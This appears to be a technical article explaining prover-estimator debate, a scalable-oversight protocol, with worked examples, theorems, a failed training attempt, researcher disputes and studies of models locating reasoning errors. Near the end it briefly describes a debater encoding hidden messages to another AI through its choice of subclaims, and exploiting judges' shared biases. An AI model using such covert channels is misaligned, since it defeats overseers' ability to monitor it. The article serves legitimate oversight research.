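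This reward penalises Bob for contradicting himself. Suppose he gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and Alice bets that this is too low. She splits the claim into four subclaims that must all be true, and Bob gives each of them an independent 99% chance. His new figures imply that the claim is 96% likely to be true, so Alice gains 0.86 times the stake on average. The software can calculate this gain without knowing whether any of the claims is true.

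In round 0, a person checks the last remaining claim, and the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces $M(z_k)$ in the formula. This claim may concern a small part, such as one line of a proof, of a longer argument that Alice never writes out. The software therefore prompts Alice for that part without showing her the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt it to the path the debate took. Cross-examination served the same purpose in the earlier protocols.

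### An example with one hidden falsehood

Suppose a program has four modules with four functions each, and one of the 16 functions has a bug. Both debaters know from a failed test that the program doesn't work, but neither can tell which function has the bug. Alice nevertheless claims that the program works. The argument has two levels ($d = 2$), each claim is true only if all four of its subclaims are, and $\rho$ is 4. The initial reward is therefore 1/64, and the stakes are 1/16 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1 in the final check.

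Bob says the program has no chance of working, so Alice doesn't get the initial reward. She then claims that each of the four modules works. Bob replies that exactly one of these claims is false, and that each is equally likely (1/4) to be the false one. If one module always fails, the program never works, which agrees with Bob's first estimate, so Alice gains nothing whichever way she bet.

Alice now has to choose a module, and she can only guess. She will probably choose one that works, in which case Bob's estimate for it is off by 1/4. She bets that the estimate is too low and claims that each of the module's four functions works. Bob still thinks the module has a 3/4 chance of working, so he gives each function a 1/16 chance of containing the bug. His figures are consistent again, and on average Alice neither gains nor loses. She then chooses a function, and Bob's estimate for it is probably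 off by only 1/16.

Alice bets once more that Bob's estimate is too low, and a person checks the function. In 15 debates out of 16 it works, and Alice gains 1/16. In the other it has the bug, and she loses 15/16. Her average gain is

$$\frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{16} - \frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{15}{16} = 0.$$

Betting the other way would also earn her nothing on average. If she had admitted at the start that the program doesn't work, and Bob had agreed, she would have received 1/64.

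Now suppose that the program does work and Alice knows it, but Bob gives exactly the same estimates as before.

| Alice's reward | One hidden bug | No bug |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 0 | 0 |
| First and second rounds, on average | 0 | 0 |
| Final check | Gains 1/16 in 15 of 16 debates, loses 15/16 in the other | Always gains 1/16 |
| Average total | 0 | 1/16 |

With his estimates, Bob loses nothing on average when there is a hidden bug, but he loses 1/16 when there isn't one. He would have lost only 1/64 by agreeing with Alice. In most individual debates, Alice gains 1/16 at the final check whether or not there is a bug, so a single debate is little evidence of which case it is. The difference appears in the average over many debates, and training responds to this average.

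The example also illustrates why the stakes have to grow. In the case without a bug, Bob is completely wrong about the program, with an error of 1, but his error is only 1/4 for each module and 1/16 for each function, and he never contradicts himself. If every stake were 1, he would deprive Alice of an initial reward of 1 and lose only 1/16 at the end, so he would gain by lying. Multiplying the stakes by 4 each round makes up for the shrinking error.

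The right factor for raising the stakes depends on how much Bob's error can shrink from one round to the next. $\rho$-stability means that if Bob's estimate for each subclaim of a correct argument is off by at most $\epsilon$, the estimate these imply for the main claim is off by at most $\rho\epsilon$. If he stays consistent, his error can therefore shrink by at most a factor of $\rho$ per round, so the protocol raises the stakes by the same factor.

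### The theorem

The main theorem concerns questions whose correct answer, yes or no, always has an argument that people could fully check given enough time. The theorem has a completeness part and a soundness part.

For completeness, Alice must be able to answer the question and every subclaim in her argument correctly, and the argument must be $\rho$-stable. If each of these conditions fails on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the questions, then on at least $1-2\gamma$ of them she has an honest strategy with

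$$\text{expected payoff} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

This holds against every possible Bob, even one with unlimited computing power.

For soundness, neither condition is necessary. Alice may use any strategy available to her, including an unstable argument full of subclaims that nobody can settle. For each such strategy there is a Bob, not much larger than Alice, who ensures that, on average over the questions,

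$$\text{expected payoff} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is a small allowance for the imperfections in Bob's estimates. It can be as small as desired, but Bob's size grows in proportion to $1/\eta^2$.

With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 2$, an Alice who is always right and can defend her answers gets at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. One who is right 80% of the time gets at most 0.0125 plus $\eta$. Alice therefore has a reason to be right more often, as long as $\eta$ is well below 0.003.

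Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a reward for honesty is not much use if it is too small for training to detect. In ordinary recursive debate, a critic who picks branches at random finds a single false leaf once in $q^d$ debates. With the new protocol, about $\rho^d$ debates are enough for a useful training signal. In the program example both numbers are 16, so the new protocol doesn't reduce the number of debates needed. It does so only if the argument still holds despite errors in several subclaims, which makes $\rho$ smaller than $q$.

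### Why a lying estimator gets caught

In the completeness proof, Alice's strategy is to answer everything truthfully, bet in the direction of the truth, and choose the subclaim for which Bob's probability is furthest from the truth.

If Bob denies a true claim, he can stay consistent and still be wrong when a person checks the last claim, or he can start telling the truth at some point. If he does the latter, his new estimates contradict his old ones and Alice collects the reward for that round. In the program example without a bug, Bob begins by saying that there is no chance the program works. If he then admits that all four modules work, he loses 1/16 in the first round. If he waits until the second round and admits that all four functions in the chosen module work, he loses 1/4 of a stake of 1/4, which is also 1/16. If he spreads the error all the way to the final check, he again loses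 1/16.

In general, let $\varepsilon_{k+1}$ be the error in Bob's probability for the claim under debate in round $k$, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be his largest error on its subclaims. Alice's average reward in that round is at least $\rho^{-k}(\varepsilon_{k+1} - \rho\,\varepsilon_k)$, because errors of at most $\varepsilon_k$ on the subclaims can explain away an error of at most $\rho\,\varepsilon_k$ on the claim itself. She gains $\varepsilon_1$ at the final check. When these are added to the initial reward, nearly all the terms cancel:

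$$\rho^{-(d+1)}(1-\varepsilon_{d+1}) + \sum_{k=1}^{d}\rho^{-k}(\varepsilon_{k+1}-\rho\,\varepsilon_k) + \varepsilon_1 = \rho^{-(d+1)} + \bigl(\rho^{-d}-\rho^{-(d+1)}\bigr)\,\varepsilon_{d+1}.$$

The last term is never negative, since $\rho$ is at least 1. Bob therefore loses least by correctly answering the original question, and Alice then gets $\rho^{-(d+1)}$.

### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

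The soundness proof has to show that Bob can protect himself against Alice even if he can't settle the subclaims. It uses ideas about what makes a forecast good. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she predicts a 60% chance of rain. But a forecaster who predicts the yearly average every day is also calibrated, even though she could make better forecasts by looking at the day's weather.

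Bob would have the same problem if he gave every module a 3/4 chance of working and Alice knew that bugs were more common in modules written just before a deadline. She could choose one of those modules and bet that his estimate was too high. His estimates have to be right on average for the modules that Alice would choose as well as for modules in general.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies how good a forecast can be for observers with limited computing power. Suppose half the people in a group are certain to have an outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient test can tell which half a person is in. A forecast of 50% for everyone is off by 50 percentage points every time. Yet a limited observer who sees the forecasts and the real outcomes can't refute it, because to that observer the outcomes look like coin tosses. Dwork and colleagues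 call a forecast outcome indistinguishable if a given class of observers can't tell real outcomes from ones drawn at random using the forecast's probabilities.

They also prove that such forecasts don't require much computation, even when the process behind the outcomes is extremely complicated. If the observers see only the forecast for the case in front of them, a forecaster about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times their size is enough, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage any of them may have. Bob's task in an obfuscated debate becomes much more manageable because, although the subclaims may be intractable, his estimates only have to satisfy an observer as limited as Alice.

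In the debate, Bob needs estimates $h(x)$ such that

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,\text{truth}}\bigl[f(x,z,h(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{z\,\sim\,h(x)}\bigl[f(x,z,h(x))\bigr]\Bigr| < \delta$$

for every test $f$ that a small program could carry out by consulting Alice a few times. Here $x$ is the question with its subclaims, $z$ is a combination of true and false answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions. The average result of any such test must be nearly the same whether the answers are the true ones or come from Bob's probabilities. Alice's reward is itself one of these tests, since calculating it requires little more than her choice of subclaim and her bet.

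Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's estimates with online gradient descent, a method that improves a guess through a series of small corrections.

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test based on Alice that can tell the current estimates from the truth by at least $\delta$.
3. If there is one, shift the estimates slightly in the direction that reduces its advantage, and adjust them so that they are still valid probabilities.
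4. Repeat until no such test is left.

For instance, if Alice does well by choosing modules written before a deadline, a correction lowers Bob's estimates for those modules. His estimates come to include anything she knows about where the errors are.

A standard result about online gradient descent implies that the procedure must stop. As the corrections continue, the average advantage of the tests falls towards zero, which is what it would have been if Bob had given the true answers throughout. After $T$ corrections, the average is at most $3\sqrt{2^q}/\sqrt{T}$. Every test that led to a correction had an advantage of at least $\delta$, so there can be at most $9\cdot 2^q/\delta^2$ corrections. With four subclaims and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 14,400, however hard the subclaims are.

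Nobody could carry out this procedure on the questions for which debate is needed, because step 2 compares the estimates with the true answers, which may take exponential time to find. But the proof only requires that a short list of corrections exists. Bob is a program that contains the right list and applies it to a new question by consulting Alice at each step, without access to the true answers. The theorem therefore guarantees that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but not that training will find it.

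With such estimates, Alice can gain very little from betting. In each round she bets on the difference between Bob's earlier probability for a claim and the result his new estimates imply. Replacing either one with the truth changes her average reward by less than $\delta$. If both are replaced, the difference is zero, so her average reward from betting is less than $2\delta$ per round. Her only other reward is the initial one, which she gets when Bob's random draw agrees with her. This happens about as often as she is right.

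A reader of the Brown-Cohen and Irving post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the debaters must have access to the same heuristics. The paper models this by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy. In practice, the debaters could be copies of one model, with Bob able to see Alice's context or reasoning. Irving accepted that the guarantee would fail if Alice were a very different or much stronger model, since she could then make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

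### Alice commits and Bob responds

In the soundness proof, Alice's strategy has to be fixed before Bob's, because his consists of corrections to her particular tricks. If she changed her strategy, he might need different corrections. The honest Alice in the completeness proof doesn't need Bob's strategy to be fixed first, because hers works against any Bob.

This fits a solution concept called a Stackelberg equilibrium. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds as well as possible. The leader chooses the strategy that will do best against the follower's best response. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the leader and Bob is the follower.

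Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice correctly answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of the questions in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. The result requires each debater to be within $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of the best payoff available, and Alice to have stable arguments that she can fully answer for all but the same fraction of questions. With $\rho = 4$, $d = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but each condition on her arguments may fail on only about one question in 6,400.

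The proof combines the two parts of the main theorem. If Alice is wrong on a fraction $\gamma$ of the questions, Bob can limit her payoff to about $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1}$. She could get nearly $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by switching to the honest strategy. In an equilibrium she can't gain much by switching, so $\gamma$ must be small. The $5\epsilon$ consists of $2\epsilon$ from exceptional questions, $\epsilon$ from Bob's imperfect estimates, and $2\epsilon$ from the debaters' slightly suboptimal play.

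For training, this suggests updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her. It also suggests using Alice's average payoff to monitor progress. If her payoff stays below the level that honesty guarantees, she is either giving wrong answers or lacks stable arguments she can defend. A high payoff is reassuring only if Bob is close to his best response, because a dishonest Alice could do well against a badly trained Bob.

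Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend giving real debaters unequal roles, with one proposing a solution and the other assessing the evidence for it. To get probabilities from a language model, researchers could ask it the same question several times or measure the probability it assigns to answering "true". Both models could also evaluate whether each step of an argument seems right, which would show where their estimates differ.

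### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they believe is the first complete attempt to train language models with this protocol. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, and larger commercial models stood in for the human who checks the final claims. Following the leader-follower scheme, they updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

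Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put nearly every probability close to 50%, even though it could read the text.

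Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, but they conclude that the failures are structural and not just a matter of scale. Their evidence for that is weak, because they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and an experiment can't test a theory about arguments if its prover can't write a relevant subclaim. The debates were also too shallow for obfuscation to arise. In addition, they trained their estimator to match the commercial models' verdicts on individual subclaims, whereas in the protocol Bob learns only from the payoffs, and nobody has to know whether most of the subclaims are true.

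### A protocol with a simpler equilibrium

Training might be easier if Bob's best strategy didn't depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the corrected version of prover-estimator debate, propose a protocol with this property for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and commits to a true-or-false answer for each one. If the conclusion depends too heavily on small errors in the subclaims, Bob can show this and win at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random to debate next.

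He uses the rule $M$ and Alice's answers to weight his choice of subclaim, so that he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false answer whenever her main claim is wrong. He can calculate these weights without knowing which answers are false, or even whether any are. After $d$ levels, he has reached a false leaf with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. In the program example, this probability is 1/16, so 72 separate debates would expose Alice's false claim with a probability of about 99%.

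In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues say that training towards such an equilibrium is much more stable in practice than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, though they report no experiments of their own. If they are right, debaters may not need to estimate probabilities for the problems that prover-estimator debate can handle.

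## What the prover-estimator guarantee covers and what is disputed

In prover-estimator debate, a good enough estimator can keep a dishonest prover's reward low whatever argument she uses. An honest prover is guaranteed her reward only if her argument is stable, so the method's usefulness depends on how many true claims have stable arguments.

### What stability requires

Suppose Alice splits a claim into $q$ subclaims. Let $z$ be the list of true answers to them, let $z'$ be a list drawn at random from Bob's probabilities, and let $M$ be the agreed rule for working out the claim from the subclaims. The decomposition is $\rho$-stable at this claim if, for every $\epsilon > 0$ and every way of assigning probabilities that gets each single subclaim wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$,

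$$\Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

An argument is stable for a question only if this holds at every claim the debate might reach. Bob's errors can be linked in any way; for instance, he may say that two subclaims are either both true or both false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider whether most of the scientific literature supports a drug when two thirds of the studies do. Suppose 8 of 12 studies are favourable. The drug loses its majority only if at least two of the eight are flawed. If each is flawed with probability at most $\epsilon$, the expected number flawed is at most $8\epsilon$, so the chance of two or more is at most $8\epsilon/2 = 4\epsilon$. Bob can reach this limit by claiming that exactly two of the eight are flawed, with every pair equally likely. Each favourable study then has a 1/4 chance of being flawed, and the drug is certain to lose its majority. The verdict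 therefore has $\rho = 4$.

The same calculation for other levels of support shows how quickly a majority becomes fragile as it gets closer to half.

| Share of studies in favour | Share of those that must be flawed to remove the majority | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 44% | 2.25 |
| Two thirds | 25% | 4 |
| 60% | 17% | 6 |
| 55% | 9% | 11 |
| 51% | 2% | 51 |

Now take a true claim that needs all $q$ of its subclaims. A single error is enough to change the verdict, so

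$$\Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] = \Pr[\text{at least one subclaim is wrong}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{q} \Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le q\,\epsilon.$$

Bob reaches the limit by never letting two errors occur together, so $\rho = q$. An honest prover then needs about $q^d$ debates to give training a useful signal, as many as a critic who picks branches at random needs.

A claim with many necessary parts is much more stable if it is false because of a single subclaim. Bob can change the verdict only by getting that subclaim wrong, so $\rho$ is 1 at that point in the tree. Fragility is mainly a problem for someone defending a true claim of this kind.

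### How a correct proof can lose

Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 12 lemmas of 12 steps each, and every step is necessary. The designers of the debate have set the stakes for $\rho = 4$ because they expected arguments like the one about the drug. Alice says the proof is correct, and Bob responds as follows.

1. He gives the proof no chance of being correct, so Alice misses the initial reward of 1/64.
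2. He says that exactly one lemma is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing.
3. Alice picks a lemma. Bob has given it an 11/12 chance of being correct, and she bets that this is too low. Bob then says that one of its 12 steps is certainly wrong. His figures now contradict each other, but in the opposite direction to her bet. The stake is 1/4, so she loses 11/48.
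4. A person checks a step and finds it correct. Bob had given it an 11/12 chance, so Alice gains 1/12.

Alice has told the truth throughout but has lost 7/48 (about 0.15). She could refuse to bet in the third step, but Bob could then switch to the truth without losing anything, and she would end with nothing. Her correct proof earns no more than a false one would.

Raising the stakes by a factor of 12 each round would restore the guarantee. But the reward for honesty would then be $1/12^3$, or 1/1,728, instead of 1/64. The designers must choose between a low $\rho$, which makes correct but delicate arguments lose, and a high one, which may make the reward too small to detect in training.

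Every question the theorem covers has at least one decomposition, since Alice can write a proof check as a series of steps and keep splitting the series in half. Both halves have to be correct, so $\rho$ is 2. For about a million steps there are 20 levels, and the guaranteed reward is $1/2^{21}$, less than one part in two million. Over 20 levels, a decomposition into two parts saves nothing compared with checking every step, even though it can look very stable.

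Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept losing some correct arguments in exchange for safety. An honest prover needs only one stable decomposition, and training should lead her towards it because unstable ones lose on average. But if she knows only unstable ones, the method fails even though both debaters know the answer.

The guarantee clearly excludes mathematical proofs, since one false lemma can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that all important questions either depend on precise reasoning, as in mathematics, or rest on a large amount of imperfect evidence, as in much of science. If so, debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the others.

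Many questions probably mix the two. A reader of the protocol's 2025 announcement gave the example of whether the largest human is male. The evidence is statistical, but when the chance that a randomly chosen man is larger than a randomly chosen woman is close to 50%, a tiny change in it reverses the answer. Among several billion people, the largest is very probably a man if that chance is even slightly above 50%, and probably a woman if it is slightly below.

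### The error in the 2025 version

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and were added as co-authors. The corrected version is dated 23 July 2026.

The problem was in the definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the original definition used conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim by itself).

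The difference matters when Bob believes that something is wrong but doesn't know where. Suppose four subclaims are all true, and Bob says that exactly one is false, with each equally likely. His marginal probability for each subclaim is off by only 1/4, but his conditional errors grow. Given that all the earlier subclaims are true, he gives the second a 1/3 chance of being false and the third a 1/2 chance, and he is certain that the fourth is false. A requirement that conditional errors be small would not cover Bob's answer, because his error on the fourth subclaim is as large as possible. Yet the next round starts from the marginal probability of a single subclaim, where Alice has an error of only 1/4 to exploit.

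The correction also changes what counts as good evidence. In 2025, the researchers explained stability with an example in which Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability and should therefore believe the main claim with, say, 95%. They argued that enough independent evidence would always make this possible through majority-vote error correction, a method that goes back to John von Neumann. Under the new definition, errors are not guaranteed to shrink in this way, because Bob may assign a 10% chance to all the evidence failing together, which gives the main claim a 10% chance of failing too. Even unanimous evidence judged by majority vote only gets $\rho$ down to about 2.

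However, the new definition is less strict about arguments in which errors add up. The corrected theorem covers arguments whose steps must all be correct, but with the tiny rewards calculated above. One reader had objected that the 2025 definition seemed to exclude such arguments.

### The size of the estimator

The theorem promises an estimator "not much larger" than the prover only in a rather technical sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs at most on the order of

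$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

operations, each of which may consult Alice. Here $n$ is the length of the question and $\eta$ is the allowance for Bob's imperfect estimates. This grows slowly with the length of the question but extremely fast with the number of subclaims per claim. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 4,096 for four subclaims, about 17 million for eight and about 69 billion for 12.

It is so large because the number of corrections to Bob's estimates can grow in proportion to $2^q$, and each correction adjusts all $2^q$ probabilities. The proof allows another factor of $2^q$ for writing out the whole distribution.

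For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that $q$ is a small constant. A review of 99 papers could not simply treat each paper as a subclaim, because $2^{297}$ is about $10^{89}$. Alice would have to group the papers and debate one group at a time. This adds levels to the tree, each of which divides the reward for honesty by $\rho$.

The allowance $\eta$ is expensive as well, because it has to be much smaller than the reward for honesty. The equilibrium theorem sets it to $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, where $\epsilon$ now controls how often Alice may be wrong. Substituting this into the bound gives

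$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2\,\rho^{2(d+1)}}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For the program with four modules of four functions each, with $\rho = 4$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, this comes to about 2.7 trillion times $n$, before any constant factor, which is far more than checking all 16 functions would take.

The guarantee is meant for much larger trees. Each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by $q$ and the bound on Bob's size by roughly $\rho^2$, so on deep trees the bound is smaller than the number of leaves only if $\rho^2$ is less than $q$. The example of the 12 drug studies narrowly misses this condition, because $q$ is 12 and $\rho^2$ is $4^2 = 16$. If $\rho$ were 2.25, $\rho^2$ would be about 5 and the condition would hold easily.

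These figures are upper bounds, and a much smaller estimator may do just as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a matching lower bound exists for constant $\rho$. The theorem does not establish how large a trained estimator would have to be, and nobody can run the construction in its proof.

### Right on average

The soundness guarantee applies to Alice's average reward over a particular distribution of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they do not prove that the judge can always tell which debater is right.

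This allows errors to be concentrated in one kind of question. If the theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly, she could still be wrong about every question of a kind that makes up 2% of the total. For a system that writes code, these might be the questions about security. The guarantee would also no longer hold if the mix of questions changed after training, because Alice's accuracy and Bob's corrections are both averaged over the original mix.

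Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that a guarantee of this kind has to be about averages, though they have not proved it. The hidden-bug example makes this plausible, since a single debate in that case gives little evidence about whether the program works.

### Does this solve the original problem?

Barnes was impressed by the 2025 paper and called it a big accomplishment to formalise the problem well enough to prove meaningful results. But she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on recursive decomposition. She found the title, "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate", a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The corrected version kept the title, but its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

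Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked her to explain and suggested two possible reasons. She might already have known that obfuscation should threaten only completeness, in which case the paper would still be significant news to most people who had heard of the problem. Or she might think that a proof that a small estimator exists is too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that she had always regarded the obfuscated-arguments problem as one of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty she and Christiano had described was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in their original post.

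Barnes seems to be right on this point. The honest physics arguments and the proof of the primality test can each fail because of one wrong step. Prover-estimator debate stops the dishonest side from benefiting in both cases, but gives the honest side little help unless it can find an argument that survives a single error. It still improves on ignoring suspicious arguments, because the judge doesn't have to recognise which arguments are suspicious and the prover has a reason to look for better ones.

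Barnes also saw hope in the possibility that obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, and in a protocol that detects when debaters can quickly tell which part of an argument to examine, as they can with the proof of the primality test but not with the factoring intervals. Such a protocol would let a judge trust some honest arguments that are long and unstable when written out for people, but it wouldn't cover knowledge that a model can't explain.

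Pfau also thought it a priority to find out how often the problem arises. He expected language models to keep generalising fairly well from questions with checkable answers to looser ones, so he thought the practical value of debate depends on how much effort it takes to make this generalisation more reliable. He proposed a test in which the debaters, but not the judge, can see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and they debate whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural for a textbook. It isn't obvious what would count as independent pieces of evidence for such a question.

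Irving agreed with Barnes that experiments are needed. He hoped for more debates between people and for datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to describe the result. All three want evidence on whether real questions have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't address.

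Irving has a much larger disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI alignment. Irving, by then chief scientist of Resolution, debated scalable oversight with him for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's opening claim that "superalignment" is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. A stability theorem can't settle this, because it assumes that institutions will train the debaters competently and choose suitable questions.

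### Why the prover must know the answers

One participant in the discussion with Barnes suggested that a good argument needs a combination of stability and compactness, and that the important question is how quickly a judge exploring the tree gains evidence about who is dishonest. Irving added that the prover must also know the answers to her own subclaims, because otherwise a mathematical trick could make almost any argument stable.

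The trick turns a table of yes-or-no answers into a polynomial. Suppose a table has 1,024 entries, one for each setting of ten yes-or-no variables. Exactly one polynomial of a simple kind, called multilinear, equals 1 wherever the entry is "yes" and 0 wherever it is "no". Its variables can also take other values, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10,006, with arithmetic done on remainders after division by the prime 10,007. Changing a single entry in the table changes the polynomial's value at more than 99.8% of all points, so a few random checks would find an error in just one entry.

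But the value at a typical point depends on every entry in the table. Alice can calculate it for 1,024 entries, but not for the $10^{308}$ intervals in the factoring debate. Her argument would be extremely stable, but she couldn't tell whether its subclaims were true. The completeness guarantee would not apply, because the honest strategy requires her to know whether each subclaim is true.

The trick also requires a formula for the computation that researchers can extend to values other than "yes" and "no", and no such formula exists for a human judge's decisions. A person can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but nobody can evaluate that person's judgement at the value 4,318.

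In complexity theory, a result relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can query the same black box, whatever is inside it. Irving argued in a June 2025 post, *The need to relativise in debate*, that results about debate need this property. The methods for checking a single system's work without a second debater don't relativise because they turn computations into polynomials. The prover-estimator theorem treats human judgement as a black box throughout, so researchers don't need a formula for what people would say. But they also can't use the best-known general method for making fragile arguments robust, so stability has to come from the subject itself, as it does when many studies support the same conclusion.

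### Errors shared by all judges, and hidden messages

The theorem also treats human judgement as the standard of truth for the final claims. Using more judges can help if their mistakes are random, but not if they all make the same mistake.

A reader in 2025 imagined that people always find negative-sounding claims improbable and positive-sounding ones probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose their tone. Suppose she leads the debate to a true claim that sounds negative. If Bob gives it a high probability, the person at the final check calls it false and he loses. If he predicts the person's mistake and gives it a low probability, he may contradict his estimate from the previous round, and Alice can bet on the contradiction instead. He could avoid the contradiction by carrying the mistake up to the original question, but then he would support a wrong answer. If Alice can get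 people to give incompatible verdicts by changing the wording, Bob may have no safe estimates at all.

One of the researchers replied that debate speeds up an enormous computation in which people would examine every branch, so if people's biases would corrupt the full computation, debate can't be trusted either. He thought some protocols might be made to withstand certain kinds of shared error, and regarded this as a major open issue. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on safety research done by AI systems. Judges of that research may share a bias, since people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

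Another gap that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list is that debaters may hide information in the subclaims. Alice can usually split up a claim honestly in many ways, and her choice doesn't affect the payoffs as long as the split is stable and she can answer its parts. For example, an author of a large program might have thousands of equally good tests to choose from. Alice could use such a choice to encode a message for another AI system while keeping every subclaim true.

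## How well language models locate flaws they can detect

Ordinary recursive debate requires the critic to locate the flaw in an argument, whereas prover-estimator debate only requires the estimator to detect that there is one. The harm that obfuscated arguments can do in practice therefore depends partly on how often a language model can detect that an argument is wrong but cannot find the faulty step.

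A model can have some of these abilities without the others: producing a correct answer, judging whether a given answer is wrong, and naming the step where it goes wrong. In the debate about RSA-2048, for example, the honest debater has the first two but not the third.

### Telling that a summary is flawed and saying why

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI found a way to measure these abilities on a common scale. They trained language models on examples written by people, mainly to summarise what a passage says about a given topic. They also trained each model to detect whether a summary had a flaw and to write a critique describing one, so the critic had access to any knowledge the model used to summarise.

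They compared the abilities by how well each one picks out good answers.

1. For generation, the model writes one answer, and people rate it.
2. For discrimination, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
3. For critique, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are, and this decides which answer to keep.

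Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct. If the model could always tell which ones were wrong, choosing between two answers would raise this to $1 - 0.4^2$, or 84%. If choosing with its yes-or-no judgements raises accuracy to 75%, but choosing with its critiques raises it only to 70%, the model seems to detect some flaws that it can't describe. Saunders and colleagues call this difference, here five percentage points, the CD gap (for critique and discrimination).

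The gap was positive for summaries and about the same size in larger and smaller models. It was also positive for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the model has to make every clause of a logical formula true and a good critique names a false clause. The gap was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for exam questions about a passage, so critiques were the better guide on those tasks.

On 3-SAT, the model was a worse critic than judge because it was not very good at naming the false clause. An intractable search can't explain the gap, since a simple program can find that clause by checking the clauses one by one.

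The result for summaries is harder to interpret. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries were often poor, and so predict that a summary is flawed without identifying a specific flaw it could describe. On the other hand, their measure slightly favours critiques, because the model can offer a low-confidence criticism and a person then judges whether it is valid. The gap was positive despite this advantage.

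The critiques still helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Saunders and colleagues also asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw. Other people found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. Even with critiques, they missed more than half of the flaws in a task that takes a person about ten minutes at most. The writers also knew where they had put the flaws, whereas a debater who makes an obfuscated argument doesn't know where its flaw is.

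### Finding the first wrong step

Summaries have no fixed order of steps, so later researchers turned to written-out reasoning, where a critic can give the number of the first faulty step. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple problems, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. In one solution, the model sorts four words and leaves one out at the fourth step. A critic has to answer "step 4" to get credit. If a solution has no mistake, the critic has to say so.

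People without special expertise found the mistakes easily and almost always agreed about where they were. The best language model, GPT-4, was right only 39.8% of the time when it read the whole solution and gave a single answer. Asking it about each step separately raised its accuracy to 52.9%. But the more elaborate methods produced more false alarms on solutions without a mistake, probably because every extra question gave the model another chance to report one.

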